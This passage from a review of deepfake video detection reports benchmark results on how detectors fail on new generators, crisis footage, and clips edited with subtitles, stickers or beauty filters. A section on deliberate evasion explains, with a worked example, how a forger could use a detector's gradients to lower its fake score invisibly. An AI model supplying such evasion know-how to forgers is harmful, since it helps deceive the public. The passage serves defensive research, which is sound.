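Li and colleagues then fine-tuned 12 image detectors on frames from both FaceForensics++ and GenVideo's training videos. A small classifier combined the frame scores using statistics such as their average, maximum and variance. The best version started from RINE, which uses a CLIP encoder, and scored 85.9, 96.6, 99.0 and 93.8 on the four collections. This supports the advice of Yermakov's team to train on a mixture of older and newer fakes. But the comparison favours the new detectors, because the face detectors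 had no generated video in their training data, and GenVideo supplied both training and test videos.

In another test, Li and colleagues kept only 20% of the forged frames in each Celeb-DF fake. FTCN's AUC fell from 88.9 to 51.2 and AltFreezing's from 92.1 to 56.3. The best fine-tuned image detector reached 77.2.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reported worse results on generated footage of disasters and other crises. It tested seven detectors, set to flag 5% of real videos as fake. On average, they caught 6.0% to 7.5% of the fakes from open-source generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from closed ones. Flagging 5% of videos at random would catch about 5% of the fakes.

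Regular retraining can help. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions of BitMind's detector on videos from recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.936 for the April 2026 version. The newer version had trained on other videos from these generators, so the gain reflects the value of new examples rather than an ability to recognise unfamiliar generators.

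### Subtitles, stickers and beauty filters

Ordinary editing can also mislead a detector. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake clips from TikTok, YouTube, Xiaohongshu, BiliBili and Kuaishou. LAA-Net's accuracy fell from 99% on its usual test data to 69% on these clips. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the decision threshold, so a threshold that doesn't suit the new clips may explain part of the drop.

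To measure the effect of each edit separately, the researchers added them one at a time to existing research videos. Xception trained on FaceForensics++ had an accuracy of 80.3% on the original videos, 62.4% with subtitles, 58.6% with watermarks, 57.7% with stickers and 48.7% with scrolling viewer comments. The most harmful edit depended on the training data, and when Xception was trained on DeeperForensics-1.0, watermarks reduced accuracy the most and scrolling comments the least. Randomly adding these edits to the training data raised accuracy on the social media clips by about 5%.

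Beauty filters increased both false alarms and missed fakes. With ResNet-50, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real images wrongly flagged as fake from 27.1% to 39.3%, and heavy face brightening raised the share of missed fakes from 21.7% to 35.0%.

*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) also reports low accuracy and AUC for every detector it tested on political deepfakes from social media, and calls detectors only a few years old largely obsolete. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) introduces a dataset of 10,000 videos that combines fakes from the newest generators with simulated reposting between platforms.

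### Deliberate evasion

The people in these tests mostly edited videos for ordinary reasons. A forger who can run the detector could instead calculate the change that best hides a fake. In the simplest version, the forger works out how the detector's fake score s responds to each pixel value x, then moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the score:

**x′ = x − ε · sign(∂s/∂x)**

Here ε is the size of the change. A 224 × 224 colour crop has 150,528 values. If each one affects the raw score by 0.00001 per brightness level, then moving every value by two levels out of 255, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces it by about 3. A raw score of 2 (an 88% probability of fake) would become −1 (27%). The face would look the same to a viewer. Random noise of the same size would have little effect on the score, because its increases and decreases would mostly cancel out. The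 usual tests with noise and blur therefore do not measure resistance to this kind of attack.

In *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reviewed detectors with public code, mostly from 2023 onwards. They found that researchers across the field did too little testing against deliberate attacks, and almost none on methods that locate altered regions.

Results for still images suggest that the weakness is serious. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's image detector on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool seven detectors. Its AUC fell from 0.969 on unaltered pictures to 0.821 under a moderate attack and 0.695 under the strongest one. The researchers who altered the pictures had not used BitMind's detector to design the changes, so an attack aimed at it would probably lower the AUC further.

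Simpler edits can also make fakes harder to detect. Miyachi and Uys cite a test on face-swapped photographs in which SBI's AUC fell from 85.7 to 36.1 after the testers shrank the images to 128 pixels. Chandra and colleagues found that background music, which forgers already add often, raised the miss rate of fine-tuned voice detectors by 26%. Because forgers could use Deepfake-Eval-2024 to design fakes that pass as real, the team plans to limit access to it until May 2027 to verified researchers and people working on detection.
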